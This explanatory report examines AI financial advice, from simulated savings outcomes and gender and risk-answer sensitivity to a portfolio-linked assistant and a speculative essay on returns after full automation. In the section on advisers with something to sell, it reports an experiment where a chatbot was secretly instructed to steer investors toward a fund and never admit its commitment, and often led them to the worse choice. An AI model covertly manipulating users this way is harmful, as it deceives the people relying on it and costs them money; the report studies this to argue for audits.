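The share of savings in the stock market rises early in working life, then falls after about age 45, in line with standard theory. By retirement, about 35% of the simulated people own some individual shares and about half own assets such as gold or crypto, but these holdings average only 2% to 3% of their savings. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar advice.

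GPT-5.2 also raised subjects people hadn't asked about. High-yield savings accounts appeared in 59% of its replies but only 3.5% of the prompts, so many people with idle cash would learn about better accounts without knowing to ask. Some replies named particular companies, including 7% that mentioned Vanguard's investment products. Tim de Silva, one of the researchers, told Stanford Graduate School of Business that there may be an incentive to get users to buy certain products. An adviser that steered people into expensive funds would lose much of its advantage.

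The near-universal share ownership comes partly from how the simulation works. After one round of advice, roughly a quarter of respondents would still own no shares. But the simulation gives each person someone else's prompt every year, so if one prompt in four leads to advice to buy no shares, only about 1 in 1,000 people would get that advice five years in a row. In reality, a nervous saver might write the same prompt every year and never be advised to buy shares. Some of the increase is still realistic, since people who build up an emergency fund first will later have money to invest.

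The simulation also doesn't allow borrowing, so it can't show whether the advice would help people with expensive loans. This is a large omission because "debt" was one of the most common words in both the prompts and the replies, and repaying consumer debt can help a poor household more than any investment.

### Where the advice departs from theory

GPT-5.2 told people to save more than they should under standard theory. Choukhmane and colleagues can explain this advice in their model only by assuming that people value next year's spending about 3% more than this year's, but most people are less patient than that. The researchers suggest that a high target might make sense if people usually save less than they are told to.

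Much of the advice followed simple rules. About 31% of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%. More than 98% of the recommended withdrawals in retirement were 4% of savings or less, in line with a popular rule of thumb. In the researchers' model, people spend their savings faster.

The advice after a job loss was worse. Income in the simulation fell by about half, and GPT-5.2 recommended cutting spending by a similar percentage, even though most people had enough savings to avoid this. In the researchers' model, spending barely falls because people draw on their emergency savings. GPT-5.2's advice would hurt poorer households most, since essentials take up more of their budget.

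GPT-5.2 also rarely told people to rebalance, which means selling some of what has risen to restore the original mix. Suppose a client has $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds, and the shares rise by 50%. Shares now make up 69% of the portfolio, and the client would have to sell $12,000 of them to return to 60%. GPT-5.2 typically explained how to invest new savings but did not suggest changing existing holdings. Swedish households undo about half of such changes on their own, so the advice on rebalancing was worse than what people already do.

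Better prompts reduced some of these problems. When the researchers supplied full financial details and told GPT-5.2 to act as a professional adviser trained in portfolio theory, it relied less on round numbers and recommended smaller spending cuts after a job loss, but it still rarely recommended rebalancing.

### Differences between users

To find out whether some people get better advice than others, Choukhmane and colleagues repeated the simulation using prompts from one group at a time. They kept everyone's pay, job losses and market returns the same, so any difference had to come from the prompts and GPT-5.2's replies to them.

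| Who wrote the prompts | Wealth at age 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People with lower financial literacy, compared with higher | 4.1% lower | 1.6 points less of their savings in shares |
| People who had not used AI for financial advice, compared with those who had | 5.7% lower | Total savings 4.3% smaller |
| Women, compared with men | 4.1% lower | 2.9 points less of their savings in shares |

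If shares are expected to return 5 percentage points a year more than safe assets, holding 2.9 percentage points less of one's savings in shares lowers the expected annual return by about 0.15 points. For someone who saves the same amount every year from age 22 to 60, this reduces wealth at 60 by 3% to 4%.

Men wrote more about stocks and investment strategies, while women wrote more about debt and safe places to keep money. GPT-5.2 might also have treated men and women differently when they asked the same question. To separate these causes, the researchers took the 83% of prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender and randomly added either "I am a man" or "I am a woman."

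Some prompts therefore carried a gender label that didn't match the writer. Among prompts with the same label, GPT-5.2 recommended putting 0.96 percentage points less in diversified share funds when a woman had written the prompt. The female label lowered the recommendation by another 0.54 points, regardless of who had written the prompt. So about two-thirds of the combined difference came from what people wrote, and one-third from how the model responded to the gender label. These figures cover a single round of advice, so they don't show how much of the lifetime difference in the table comes from each source.

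The researchers ran the same test for race and found smaller differences, with no clear effect from the labels. This may be because developers train models not to respond to statements such as "I am Black". A name or a style of writing could still affect the advice.

The gender effect extends beyond GPT-5.2. Foltyn and Olsson (2026), in *The Worth of a "Wo"*, gave 33 models from five companies identical prompts except for the word "man" or "woman". On average, the models recommended that women put 1.8 percentage points less into share funds than men. More information about the investor reduced the difference but didn't eliminate it.

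Human advisers don't treat men and women equally either. In *Gender differences in financial advice*, Bucher-Koenen, Hackethal and colleagues (2025) used the minutes of about 27,000 client meetings and found that advisers recommended funds with higher fees to women, even after accounting for risk. Women were also less likely to get a rebate on a fund's upfront fee. Unlike advice to hold slightly fewer shares, a higher fee costs a client money without reducing her risk.

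### How much depends on one answer

Most financial advisers ask clients how much risk they are willing to take, and AI models weigh the answer heavily. *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* (Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern across 32 models. In *One Size Fits None*, GPT-4o advised 1,000 invented clients by applying a few simple rules to each, much like a decision tree. Rumpf and colleagues found that one model's advice responded about three times as strongly to a client's stated risk tolerance as human advisers' advice did.

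This matters more because people often give inconsistent answers. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, used an American survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. Respondents chose from four answers, ranging from no risk to substantial risk. The average answer barely changed, but 41% of people chose a different one the second time.

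The researchers described 800 of these households to seven models: Mistral Large 4, Grok 4.7, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. They asked about each household twice, changing only the answer to the risk question. The recommended share of savings in stocks moved by an average of 10 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people who had changed their answer, it moved by 24 to 35 points. When the researchers repeated the same prompt, it moved by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

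The financial crisis between the two surveys may have changed some people's attitudes. But the results were similar for 171 people in Germany and Switzerland who answered a different risk question twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between.

Some response to a new answer is reasonable, because it contains some information about the client. Bakshi and colleagues used a standard formula to estimate how much. It compares the answer's reliability, measured by the correlation between people's two answers, with how well facts such as age and wealth predict the answer:

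Weight on the new answer = (reliability − share explained by facts) ÷ (1 − share explained by facts)

The reliability here is 0.47 and the facts explain 0.21 of the variation, so the weight is 0.26 ÷ 0.79, or about a third. If a model would raise the stock share by 27 points for a client known to be one level more willing to take risks, it should raise it by only about 9 points after a single answer. By this standard, the models changed their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times too much. The estimate assumes that nearly all changes in people's answers are errors, and that a model told that an answer is very reliable treats it as the client's true attitude. Even at a reliability of 0.8, which is higher than any figure the researchers know of for a single question, six of the seven models would still respond too strongly.

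Younger and poorer people got the least stable advice. The recommendation moved by an average of 20.4 points for people under 40 and 10 points for those 60 and over. It moved by 17.1 points for the poorest third of households and 11.2 for the richest third. The sample leaves out households with less than $5,000 in financial assets, so the difference between rich and poor could be larger across the whole population.

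Other factors explain most of the difference by wealth. The typical household in the poorest third was 40 years old, compared with 55 in the richest third, and the models respond more strongly to younger clients because they limit how much older clients put into stocks. Poorer people also changed their answers more often, and their changes were more likely to involve the most cautious answer, for which the models recommended almost no stocks. Before accounting for age, income and education, a household with ten times as much wealth as another had a swing 2.2 points smaller. After accounting for them, the difference was 0.8 points and could easily have been due to chance.

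A warning that people's answers are unreliable made most models' advice steadier, but it also pushed cautious clients towards the middle. For people who said they would take no risk, the recommended share in stocks rose from 4% to 22%. Asking clients about an answer that differed from their previous one worked much better. In a test with scripted replies, the advice moved by only 1.9 points if the client said the new answer was a mistake, compared with 33.5 without the question. If the client said the change was deliberate, the models still responded fully. Real clients may reply less clearly, but a chatbot can ask the question at almost no cost.

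Advice also varies between AI tools. Quartz (2026) reported that when Swarn Chatterjee, Brenda Cude and Gianni Nicolini asked several tools the same questions, the recommended emergency fund ranged from $19,500 to $37,500. A household with $30,000 in savings would have $10,500 left to invest if it followed the lowest recommendation and nothing if it followed the highest.

### Comparison with professional advisers

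King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes a study that compared 190 professional advisers with nine language models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. Each adviser and model chose one of seven portfolios for ten fictional clients, all wealthy. Most models chose safer portfolios than the human advisers did, though some newer ones chose riskier portfolios and one setup of GPT-5.2 closely matched the humans.

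Following the most cautious model's recommendation would turn £100,000 into an estimated £189,100 over 20 years, compared with £230,700 for the average human recommendation. The difference is about 1 percentage point a year, so a typical adviser's fee of 1% would eliminate nearly all of it. If the fee were above 1.03%, the client would earn more by following even the most cautious model.

The study concludes that the models' caution reduced long-term volatility very little. *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025), an earlier version that tested only ChatGPT and Gemini, estimated that moving to the next safer portfolio lowered returns by about 1 point a year but changed volatility over a ten-year horizon by only about 0.35 points. These estimates depend heavily on the paper's market forecasts. In the textbook example with a 5-point premium and 20% volatility, giving up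 1 point of return means moving 20% of the portfolio out of shares, which lowers yearly volatility by 4 points. A client who might need the money within a few years could reasonably prefer the safer portfolio.

The human advisers were not an ideal standard either. In the earlier version, those who owned more shares themselves also held more shares for their real clients. Most models didn't have this problem, although Gemini copied the adviser's preferences when the prompt described the adviser. The human advisers answered in late 2019 and early 2020, years before the models existed. Over a third of their real clients had more than $30 million, so their recommendations provide little evidence about the advice someone with $20,000 would get.

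### Would the advice narrow the gap?

If ordinary savers followed GPT-5.2's advice exactly, the gap in risk-taking would shrink a great deal. Moving from 30% to 65% in shares would raise the expected return on their savings by about 1.75 percentage points a year, if shares return 5 points a year more than safe assets. They would hold about as much of their financial wealth in risky assets as the richest Swedes, who hold 60%. They would also be well diversified, unless they asked for shares that would beat the market.

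That much risk would suit some people better than others. In the textbook model, people should move out of shares as they near retirement, because they have less future pay to rely on. The allocation to shares that GPT-5.2 recommends falls less steeply with age than the one in the researchers' model, so an older client could earn a higher return than before but take too much risk.

*One Advisor for the Whole World* put the same investment problem to leading models in 21 countries and found that they did not account for the household's balance sheet, even when the prompt stated it. Two people with $50,000 in savings could therefore get the same advice even if one owns a home outright and the other has a mortgage of five times their income. The second person is probably less wealthy and already bears more risk.

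AI advice would do less to equalize investments in private companies. In *How large language models incorporate venture capital into investor portfolios*, four reasoning models recommended more venture capital to accredited investors, who meet the legal test for private deals, than to ordinary investors. This advice is sensible under current rules, but it leaves the difference in access unchanged.

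Differences in how people write their prompts would recreate only a little of the gap. The difference between men's and women's prompts costs 0.15 points, less than a tenth of the 1.75 points people could gain from following the advice. The difference by financial literacy is even smaller. Choukhmane and colleagues didn't compare the prompts of rich and poor people, but even a difference twice as large as the one between men and women would leave most of the benefit.

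Clients' answers about risk could matter much more. In the tests by Bakshi and colleagues, each step towards a more cautious answer lowered the recommended share in stocks by about 20 to 28 percentage points, which reduced expected return by 1 to 1.4 percentage points. If poorer clients typically answered one level more cautiously than richer clients, the models would preserve a large part of the gap by doing what each client asked. An adviser would have to ask why a client is cautious to tell whether the caution is justified.

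## What investors do with AI advice and what they gain

Following GPT-5.2's advice exactly would greatly change most people's savings, but people can ignore it. On an American investment platform, investors who began using an AI assistant bought more index funds, and the better diversification was worth about 0.4 percentage points a year. In experiments, most people moved only part of the way towards the AI's recommendation. Many also chose the worse of two funds after a chatbot with hidden instructions promoted it.

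### Who uses AI to invest

Most investors in recent surveys use AI in some way. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) cites a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors in which 62% used AI tools for investment decisions, although only 22% used them to assist with portfolio decisions. SoFi's *AI investing survey 2026* (2026) reports 75%, but SoFi sells investment services. In a British survey of 836 small investors, 54% had used AI to look up investment information and 43% said they would use it when deciding where to invest, according to Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026).

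The rich don't appear to be far ahead of others in using AI for their finances. *How AI has gone mainstream with ultra-high-net-worth investors* (Almazora, 2026) reports that 54% of 251 ultra-wealthy Americans surveyed by the bank BNY used AI to inform their financial decisions. Among more than 1,000 American investors aged 35 to 60 with at least $500,000, only 36% used chatbots for investment advice, and 19% wouldn't trust AI with any financial task, according to DIY Investor's *Gen Z* (2025). The same article reports that 70% of Gen Z, the generation now in their teens and twenties, use AI, though that figure covers financial matters in general.

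These surveys can't show whether AI use rises or falls with wealth, because their questions differed. An "AI tool" could be a stock screener in a broker's app, while advice from a chatbot is a narrower category. Because the surveys cover people who already invest, they also provide little evidence about households that own no shares, which an adviser could help to start investing.

### An AI assistant linked to real portfolios

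The most direct evidence on what people do with AI advice comes from Mezzi, an American service that lets customers link accounts from different banks and brokers and view them together. In November 2024, it added an assistant that runs on ChatGPT and Gemini. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, matched customers' questions and the assistant's answers with the customers' later trades and holdings.

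According to Gupta (2026) in *Your Portfolio on AI*, the data contain about 70,000 questions and answers. Gupta chairs Baldinger's doctoral committee, so this account is not independent. Investors asked about buying a fund in 3.5% of their questions, but the assistant recommended one in 18% of its answers. When investors didn't mention a particular stock, about 90% of the assistant's buy recommendations were for funds.

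Within ten trading days, investors acted on 36% of the answers that recommended buying something. Some may have planned to buy anyway, so this figure alone doesn't measure the assistant's influence.

Baldinger estimated that influence by comparing people who had started using the assistant with people who started later. Suppose an early user raises the share of index funds in new purchases from 33% to 43%, while someone who hasn't started yet goes from 33% to 35% over the same months. Market conditions could explain the 2-point rise they share, so the estimated effect is 8 points. The actual estimate was 7.6 points. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and the change appeared in the first month and remained nine months later. The investments people bought also had lower fees and 11% to 14% less idiosyncratic volatility.

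One weakness is that people may turn to an assistant when they have already decided to put their finances in order. A change to the assistant makes this explanation less likely. In December 2025, Mezzi rewrote the assistant's hidden instructions to encourage recommendations of specific investments, then reversed the change in January. The share of answers that explicitly recommended buying something rose from 18% to 33%, then fell to 6%. The share of funds in investors' purchases rose by 8 percentage points, then fell by the same amount. Investors didn't choose the timing, although the turn of the year is unusual because many Americans sell shares then for tax reasons.

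Baldinger measured the benefit as a fall in return loss, the return investors give up each year through poor diversification. Return loss fell by 0.43 percentage points a year on average, and by 1.01 points for the least diversified portfolios.

As with the Swedish households, investors would earn that much more only if they also took more market risk. Otherwise, the benefit is a safer portfolio. By the Swedish study's benchmark, the average gain equals cutting volatility from 19.5% to about 18.5%, which would raise the portfolio's compound annual return by about 0.2 percentage points.

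Mezzi's customers are not typical savers. They already owned investments, and index funds made up only about a third of their purchases before they used the assistant, so they had plenty of room to improve. Mezzi also charges a flat $399 a year instead of a percentage of assets, which suits larger portfolios better. A gain of 0.43 percentage points covers the fee only on a portfolio above about $93,000, and a gain of 1.01 points only above about $40,000. For someone with $20,000, the fee would be 2% of the portfolio every year.

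The estimate also applies only to people who chose to use the assistant. They are probably more willing to take its advice than people who avoid it, so giving the assistant to everyone would probably have a smaller average effect. Early users may also respond more strongly than later ones, even if both groups invested the same way before using it.

Baldinger worked for Mezzi as an unpaid contractor and has no financial interest in it, but the company advertises that an NYU study, apparently this one, found a 15% improvement in risk-adjusted returns. The improvement is proportional, so a portfolio that earned 5 percentage points above the risk-free rate would earn 5.75 points above it at the same volatility.

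The assistant may have been persuasive because it could see each customer's portfolio. Gupta reports that customers were more likely to follow answers that discussed their own holdings, while other personal details made no detectable difference. This doesn't prove that discussing their holdings caused customers to follow the advice, because they may have asked more detailed questions when they were ready to act.

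### How far people follow a recommendation

Choi and colleagues tested what happens when everyone gets standard advice instead. In spring 2024, they asked 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 to divide an imaginary pension among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on how the chosen portfolio performed. Each person then saw one of two recommendations and could revise their choices. The aggressive recommendation put most of the money in a few products, while the conservative one was more diversified. Half of each group also received a short explanation.

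After seeing the recommendation, 81% of participants changed their portfolios. Of those, 95% moved towards the advice, but on average they made only about half of the suggested change. The gap between the final portfolios of people who saw the aggressive recommendation and those who saw the conservative one was about 37% of the gap between the two recommendations. For example, if the aggressive advice put 70% in high-risk products and the conservative advice put 30%, the first group would end up with about 15 percentage points more in those products than the second.

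The advice changed how much risk people took, but the groups had no detectable difference in Sharpe ratios. The experiment had no group that revised its choices without advice, so it can't show how much better either recommendation was than no advice. The explanations didn't make people follow the advice more closely. Participants who wrongly believed their original portfolio was better than the recommended one changed it as much as others did, but moved it less towards the recommendation.

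Choi and colleagues contrast their study with a field experiment by Yang and colleagues (2026), in which customers of a savings bank received advice before a series of choices between two options. The advice came from an AI system built for that task, not a general chatbot. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) report the experiment's finding that adding a human adviser could make customers more willing to follow the AI. If other banks' customers respond the same way, the cheapest service may not change behavior the most, and small savers would be the hardest to provide with a human adviser.

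Other research suggests that people don't need a human to reassure them. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) reports three experiments in which 1,176 people received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. They were more likely to follow ChatGPT's recommendations. Both results could be right, since people might prefer AI when they have to choose but be most comfortable with AI and a human together.

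AI could also help people who own no shares to start investing. *The double-edged mind* (Damm, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 374 people received a chatbot, a search engine or no extra source of information. Those with a chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and stay invested. But people could also prompt the chatbot to confirm what they wanted to believe. For example, a nervous saver who asks for reasons to avoid shares may get a convincing list.

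Whether inexperienced investors gain more than experienced ones depends on how they use AI. In a 2024 study by Alex Kim and colleagues, participants forecast companies' earnings after reading either transcripts of conference calls or AI summaries suited to their level of knowledge. According to LeCompte's *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors*, the summaries improved accuracy by 18% for sophisticated participants and 7% for others. But on Mezzi, the people with the worst diversification gained most. Knowledge helps investors interpret a company's results, but they need little of it to buy a broad index fund.

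### When the adviser has something to sell

The advice on Mezzi came from a company that charges its users. A free adviser could earn money from fund companies instead, and the experiment by Greubel and colleagues shows how much that could matter. It had 3,700 participants, of whom 2,300 were investors and the rest played advisers or banks. Each investor set up a savings plan with six equal payments, then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. Fund A charged 2 units on each payment and 9% of the final balance. Fund B charged 6 units on each payment and 3% of the final balance. For either fund:

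Final balance = (payment − charge per payment) × (1 − final fee) × growth of the index

For a payment of 50 units, the first two terms give 43.7 for Fund A and 42.7 for Fund B. For a payment of 100 units, they give 89.2 for Fund A and 91.2 for Fund B. Fund A is better for payments up to 66 units and Fund B for larger ones, whatever the index does. Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund.

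Some investors could ask a chatbot that ran on GPT-5 mini. When the researchers asked the model neutrally, it picked the better fund in 99% of 1,000 trials. But in the experiment, a random draw determined which fund it promoted. The researchers instructed it to steer investors subtly and never admit that it was committed to one fund, according to Evidence Investor.

| Adviser | Investors who chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Investors who chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
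|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated interest | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank, interest disclosed | 90% | 35% |
| Untrained human on commission, interest disclosed | 80% | 49% |

Disclosing the bank's interest made no significant difference, but the disclosure was incomplete. Investors knew that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus based on their choice, but not which fund would trigger it. A warning that the bank earns more from Fund A might have worked better, though Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2026) in which explicitly labeling sponsored products did not significantly reduce a chatbot's influence on shoppers.

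The chatbot changed more people's choices than the human advisers did. In a smaller test with professional financial advisers, the chatbot's lead narrowed but didn't disappear. GPT-5 mini rated the conversations for persuasiveness on a nine-point scale, giving the chatbot an average of 6.2 and the humans 4.7. The same model wrote the chatbot's messages, so its ratings may be biased toward its own style.

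The stakes were also very low. At the index's average growth rate, choosing the worse fund would cost someone who paid in 50 units at a time about 3 pence, and no investor's expected loss was more than about 9 pence. People might check a chatbot's claims more carefully before investing their own savings. But real funds have more complicated fees, and few people have a simple formula for comparing them.

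If the chatbot promoted funds at random, about 61% of investors would choose the better fund, slightly fewer than with no advice. It would have to promote the better fund at least 55% of the time to improve on no advice. An adviser that recommended whichever fund paid it most could easily fall short of that, because funds with high fees can afford to pay more for promotion.

Even a small bias towards expensive funds would cancel the gains measured on Mezzi. On a $50,000 portfolio, a 0.43-point gain is worth $215 a year, while a fund that charges half a point more than a comparable one costs an extra $250 a year. The $399 subscription also costs more than the average gain on a portfolio of that size, so a free adviser would be tempting. Wealthier investors can more easily pay for advice that doesn't depend on sellers, which could leave small savers with the most biased advice.

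General chatbots have so far tended to name cheap products, such as index funds from Vanguard or Fidelity, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. But the change to Mezzi's hidden instructions shows that a provider can easily alter what its customers buy. One provider accounted for 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, according to *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, so a similar change by that provider could affect far more people.

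Brokers are also beginning to connect AI to customers' accounts. In August 2026, the German company Scalable Capital let customers connect their accounts to outside assistants such as ChatGPT, while the American broker Public built its own assistant, according to PYMNTS's *Retail Investing Opens Up to AI Assistants*. An outside assistant could warn a customer about the broker's expensive products, but an assistant the broker controls might not, and its access to the customer's holdings could make its advice more persuasive.

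Fabian Herweg, who worked on the two-fund experiment, wants rules that require advice to serve customers' interests, backed by monitoring and audits, according to the University of Bayreuth (2026). An auditor could test a chatbot much as the experiment did, by giving it thousands of pairs of funds in which one is clearly better and counting how often it recommends the worse one. The audit would have to test the assistant that customers use, with its hidden instructions, because the underlying model might answer correctly without them.

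### How the gains compare with the wealth gap

Measured in percentage points, the gains on Mezzi look large beside some of the gaps between rich and poor investors:

| Gain or gap | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Mezzi users, average fall in return loss | 0.43 |
| Mezzi users with the least diversified portfolios | 1.01 |
| American wealth managers' clients, below $3 million and above $100 million | 0.45 |
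| Norwegian financial wealth, 10th and 90th percentiles | 1.6 |
| Norwegian total assets after interest, median and 99th percentile | 1.9 |
| American net worth, 20th–40th percentiles and top 1% | 4.6 |

The average gain on Mezzi almost equals the gap between the returns earned by small and very large clients of American wealth managers. But the gain may come as lower risk instead of a higher return, so it wouldn't necessarily close that gap.

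The gain also applies only to the investments that the assistant helps with, whereas the gaps in returns on total assets in Norway and on net worth in America include homes and private businesses. The homeowner in the earlier fee example has $180,000 of net worth and $30,000 in funds, so a gain of 0.43 points on the funds would be worth $129 a year, or 0.07% of net worth. The wealthy household, with $5 million of net worth and $1 million in funds, would gain $4,300, or 0.09%. The same gain on their funds would therefore slightly widen the gap between the two households' returns on net worth.

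The gap would narrow if poorer investors gained more from advice than richer ones. If the homeowner's portfolio was poorly diversified and advice raised its annual return by 1.01 percentage points, the gain would be worth $303 a year, or 0.17% of net worth. Larger gains for poorer investors are plausible in India, where the smallest accounts were the least diversified, but less so in Sweden, where richer households lost more to poor diversification.

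Advice to own more shares could raise poorer households' returns more than better diversification would. The simulation moved households from 30% to 65% in shares. If they made only 37% of that move, a rough estimate based on the Korean experiment, they would hold about 43% in shares, and their expected return would rise by about 0.65 percentage points a year instead of 1.75. They would also bear more market risk, whereas Mezzi's users gained by removing risk that earned them no extra return.

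## Returns by wealth after full automation

Today, a household that earns a poor return on its savings can still get richer by working. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagine a world where this is no longer possible because machines can do all economically valuable work, including investing. They conclude that richer investors would probably still earn higher returns, and that without heavy taxes on capital, nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when the change happened, or to their heirs.

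Full automation here means that machines can supply every good and service, or a close substitute, and that capital (everything productive besides labor) is abundant. People might still work, and might even earn high wages, but production wouldn't depend on them.

The case for a lasting gap in returns starts with the rich being able to spend more on advice. If AI made all investment decisions, talented investors would have no advantage, and two people who spent the same amount would get equally good advice. Some investments would still have fixed costs, which take a smaller share of a larger investment. The fastest-growing companies would often stay private, because outsiders can't easily value their technology. And new fortunes would stop overtaking old ones once the founders of companies were machines that somebody already owned.

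### Why inequality would stop correcting itself

Piketty argued that capital accumulation has tended to widen inequality for centuries. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because machines have needed workers to run them. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer. As owners add machines, they earn less on each one, and wages rise because every worker has more equipment.

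Suppose all the capital in a country is worth $100 trillion and earns 5%, or $5 trillion a year. If the owners double that capital and the return falls to 2%, they earn $4 trillion, while workers earn more. After full automation, the new machines would not need workers, so the return might stay at 5%. The owners would then earn $10 trillion, and wages would not rise.

The historical evidence supports the first case. Capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between about 20% and 40%. Trammell and Patel also cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labor, at least in the United States.

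If labor's share of income fell towards zero, income would become about as unequal as the ownership of capital. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. Shares are even more concentrated, with the richest 1% of households owning 54% of listed shares and the poorest half owning 1%. The essay suggests the Gini coefficient for income could reach about 0.95, compared with a record of 0.63 in South Africa in 2014. It would stay at that level if everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same share of income, earned the same return and suffered no sudden losses. If the rich earned higher returns, it would keep rising.

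### Why a gap matters more when returns are high

When two investors reinvest everything, the ratio between their fortunes changes according to a simple formula:

Ratio after some years = starting ratio × e^(difference in returns × years)

Here e is about 2.718 and the returns compound continuously. The table shows how many times larger the ratio becomes:

| Difference in returns | After 10 years | After 30 years | After 100 years |
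|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.11 | 1.35 | 2.7 |
| 2 points | 1.22 | 1.82 | 7.4 |
| 10 points | 2.7 | 20 | 22,000 |

An investor who starts ten times as rich as another and earns 10 percentage points more a year would be about 200 times as rich after 30 years.

The formula depends only on the difference between returns, so a 1-point gap has the same effect whether returns are around 5% or 50%. High returns still matter because some disadvantages grow with them. A fund manager who keeps a fifth of the profits costs an investor 1 point when the assets earn 5%, but 10 points when they earn 50%. Savings that sit idle for one month a year lose about 0.4 points at 5% and 4 points at 50%. A flat annual fee of 1% costs about a point at either rate.

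Trammell and Patel expect returns under full automation to be many times higher than 5%. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell added that the size of the returns depends on how one measures them. One robot might build 100 more in a year, but if the price of robots fell almost as fast, their owner could buy only a little more with them. But falling prices wouldn't narrow the gap between two robot owners, since both fortunes would lose value in the same proportion.

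### Equal advice and unequal budgets

The claim that individual talent would stop mattering is plausible for listed shares, where talent explains little of the difference in returns even now. It would be a bigger change if talent stopped mattering in private businesses, where some Norwegian owners persistently earn much higher returns than others.

Trammell and Patel allow for an early exception. A trading firm such as Jane Street, which has spent years collecting its own knowledge, might get more out of the same spending on AI than a newcomer. They expect this advantage to fade as old knowledge becomes less relevant, just as the Knights Templar's experience as big investors in the Middle Ages would be of little help with AI. The comparison is less convincing for a firm that keeps spending its profits on new data, which could renew its lead every year.

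Even with equal skill, the rich would have an advantage if the cost of good advice grew more slowly than the sum invested. Suppose that earning a certain return on 100 times as much money takes only ten times as much advice:

| Sum invested | Yearly cost of advice | Cost as a share of the sum | Share if AI becomes 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $300 | 3% | 0.03% |
| $1 million | $3,000 | 0.3% | 0.003% |
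| $100 million | $30,000 | 0.03% | 0.0003% |

At the original price, the largest investor earns almost 3 points more than the smallest. When AI becomes 100 times cheaper, the advantage almost disappears. It would persist only if investors responded by buying more advice and the extra advice kept raising their returns, as in Arrow's model of research. That can't happen for everyone who trades listed shares, since one trader's gain is another's loss. Extra advice is more likely to keep raising returns when investors are choosing which factories to build or which inventions to develop.

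Small savers could also share the cost of advice. A fund that collected $10,000 from each of ten million people could buy the same advice as a person with $100 billion. Economies of scale therefore favor large pools of money, whoever owns them. In a note added to the essay in January 2026, Trammell and Patel accept that people in such a world would want to give their capital to a few managers for a share of the profits, if they could do so at no cost and borrow freely against the income. Their argument depends on obstacles to pooling, such as managers' fees, restrictions on what funds may own, and companies that choose their own investors.

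### Whether the fastest-growing companies would stay private

Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now, according to Trammell and Patel, who attribute the rise mainly to intangible assets such as software and secret methods. Outsiders struggle to value these assets, and a company that explains them in public may help its competitors. Large investors can afford to investigate, so they are willing to pay more for such a company than the public is. Extreme inequality would also weaken a company's main reason to list its shares, since ordinary savers would have little money to invest.

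The effect on the gap depends on how much capital is private. If 19% of capital is private and earns 5 percentage points more than the rest, an investor who owns a proportional share of all capital earns about 1 point more than one who owns only listed companies. If half were private, the difference would be 2.5 points.

Competition among the rich would also tend to shrink the gap in returns. If private companies offered better returns for the same risk, wealthy investors would sell listed shares to buy into them. This would raise the price of private stakes and lower the price of listed shares until both offered similar returns. The gap would last only if something limited how much even the rich could invest privately, and the gains would then go to the few investors the companies accepted.

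Events in 2026 have tested the prediction that the best companies would stay private. The essay's example of a company closed to American retirement savers was xAI, but xAI's new owner, SpaceX, listed its shares six months after the essay appeared. SpaceX joined the Nasdaq 100 in July, which could put its shares in many retirement accounts, according to ABC News' *SpaceX joins the Nasdaq 100, clearing way for potential investment influx* (2026). Companies usually reserve 5% to 10% of a large technology offering for individuals, but SpaceX reserved 30%, even more than Anthropic did, according to Randall.

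Even so, *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some private investors who bought Anthropic shares in March 2025 had made about 15 times their money by the listing. People who buy after a listing have often done badly. *Anthropic Just Finished Its First Day as a Public Company* (Phillips, 2026) looked at six of the biggest technology listings from Facebook's onward. Six months after listing, five of the six were below their first-day closing price, and $60,000 spread across all of them had earned about $10,000 less than an index fund. Six companies are a small sample, and Anthropic is an exceptional success, but both examples suggest that being able to buy shares after a listing is a poor substitute for getting in earlier.

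Trammell sounded more relaxed about this in the June interview with Patel. He said that owning a slice of the whole economy is already "not that hard", because well under 20% of the value of American companies, excluding tiny ones, is in private companies. He expects AI to make it easier for companies to go public, for example by reducing the work of disclosure. Patel was more worried that a few companies would capture most of the gains and that ordinary savers would miss them.

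Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago who also took part, said the outcome depends on who profits from AI. Most of the benefits of electricity went to the companies and households that used it, so an investor in a broad index did well without picking the right power company. With social media, the platforms kept much of the profit. Freely available AI models that stay only a few months behind the best ones would make AI more like electricity.

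Trammell and Patel describe a race between AI and the growth of private companies. AI could narrow the gap in returns by valuing intangible assets for small investors, pooling their savings cheaply or removing other obstacles to investing, while the growth of private companies would widen it. They think the gap is unlikely to vanish and even less likely to reverse. A reversal does seem unlikely, because a rich investor can usually buy whatever a poor one can. But some opportunities are too small to matter to the rich, such as a project that can accept only $10,000, which could double a small saver's wealth.

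### Founders and old fortunes

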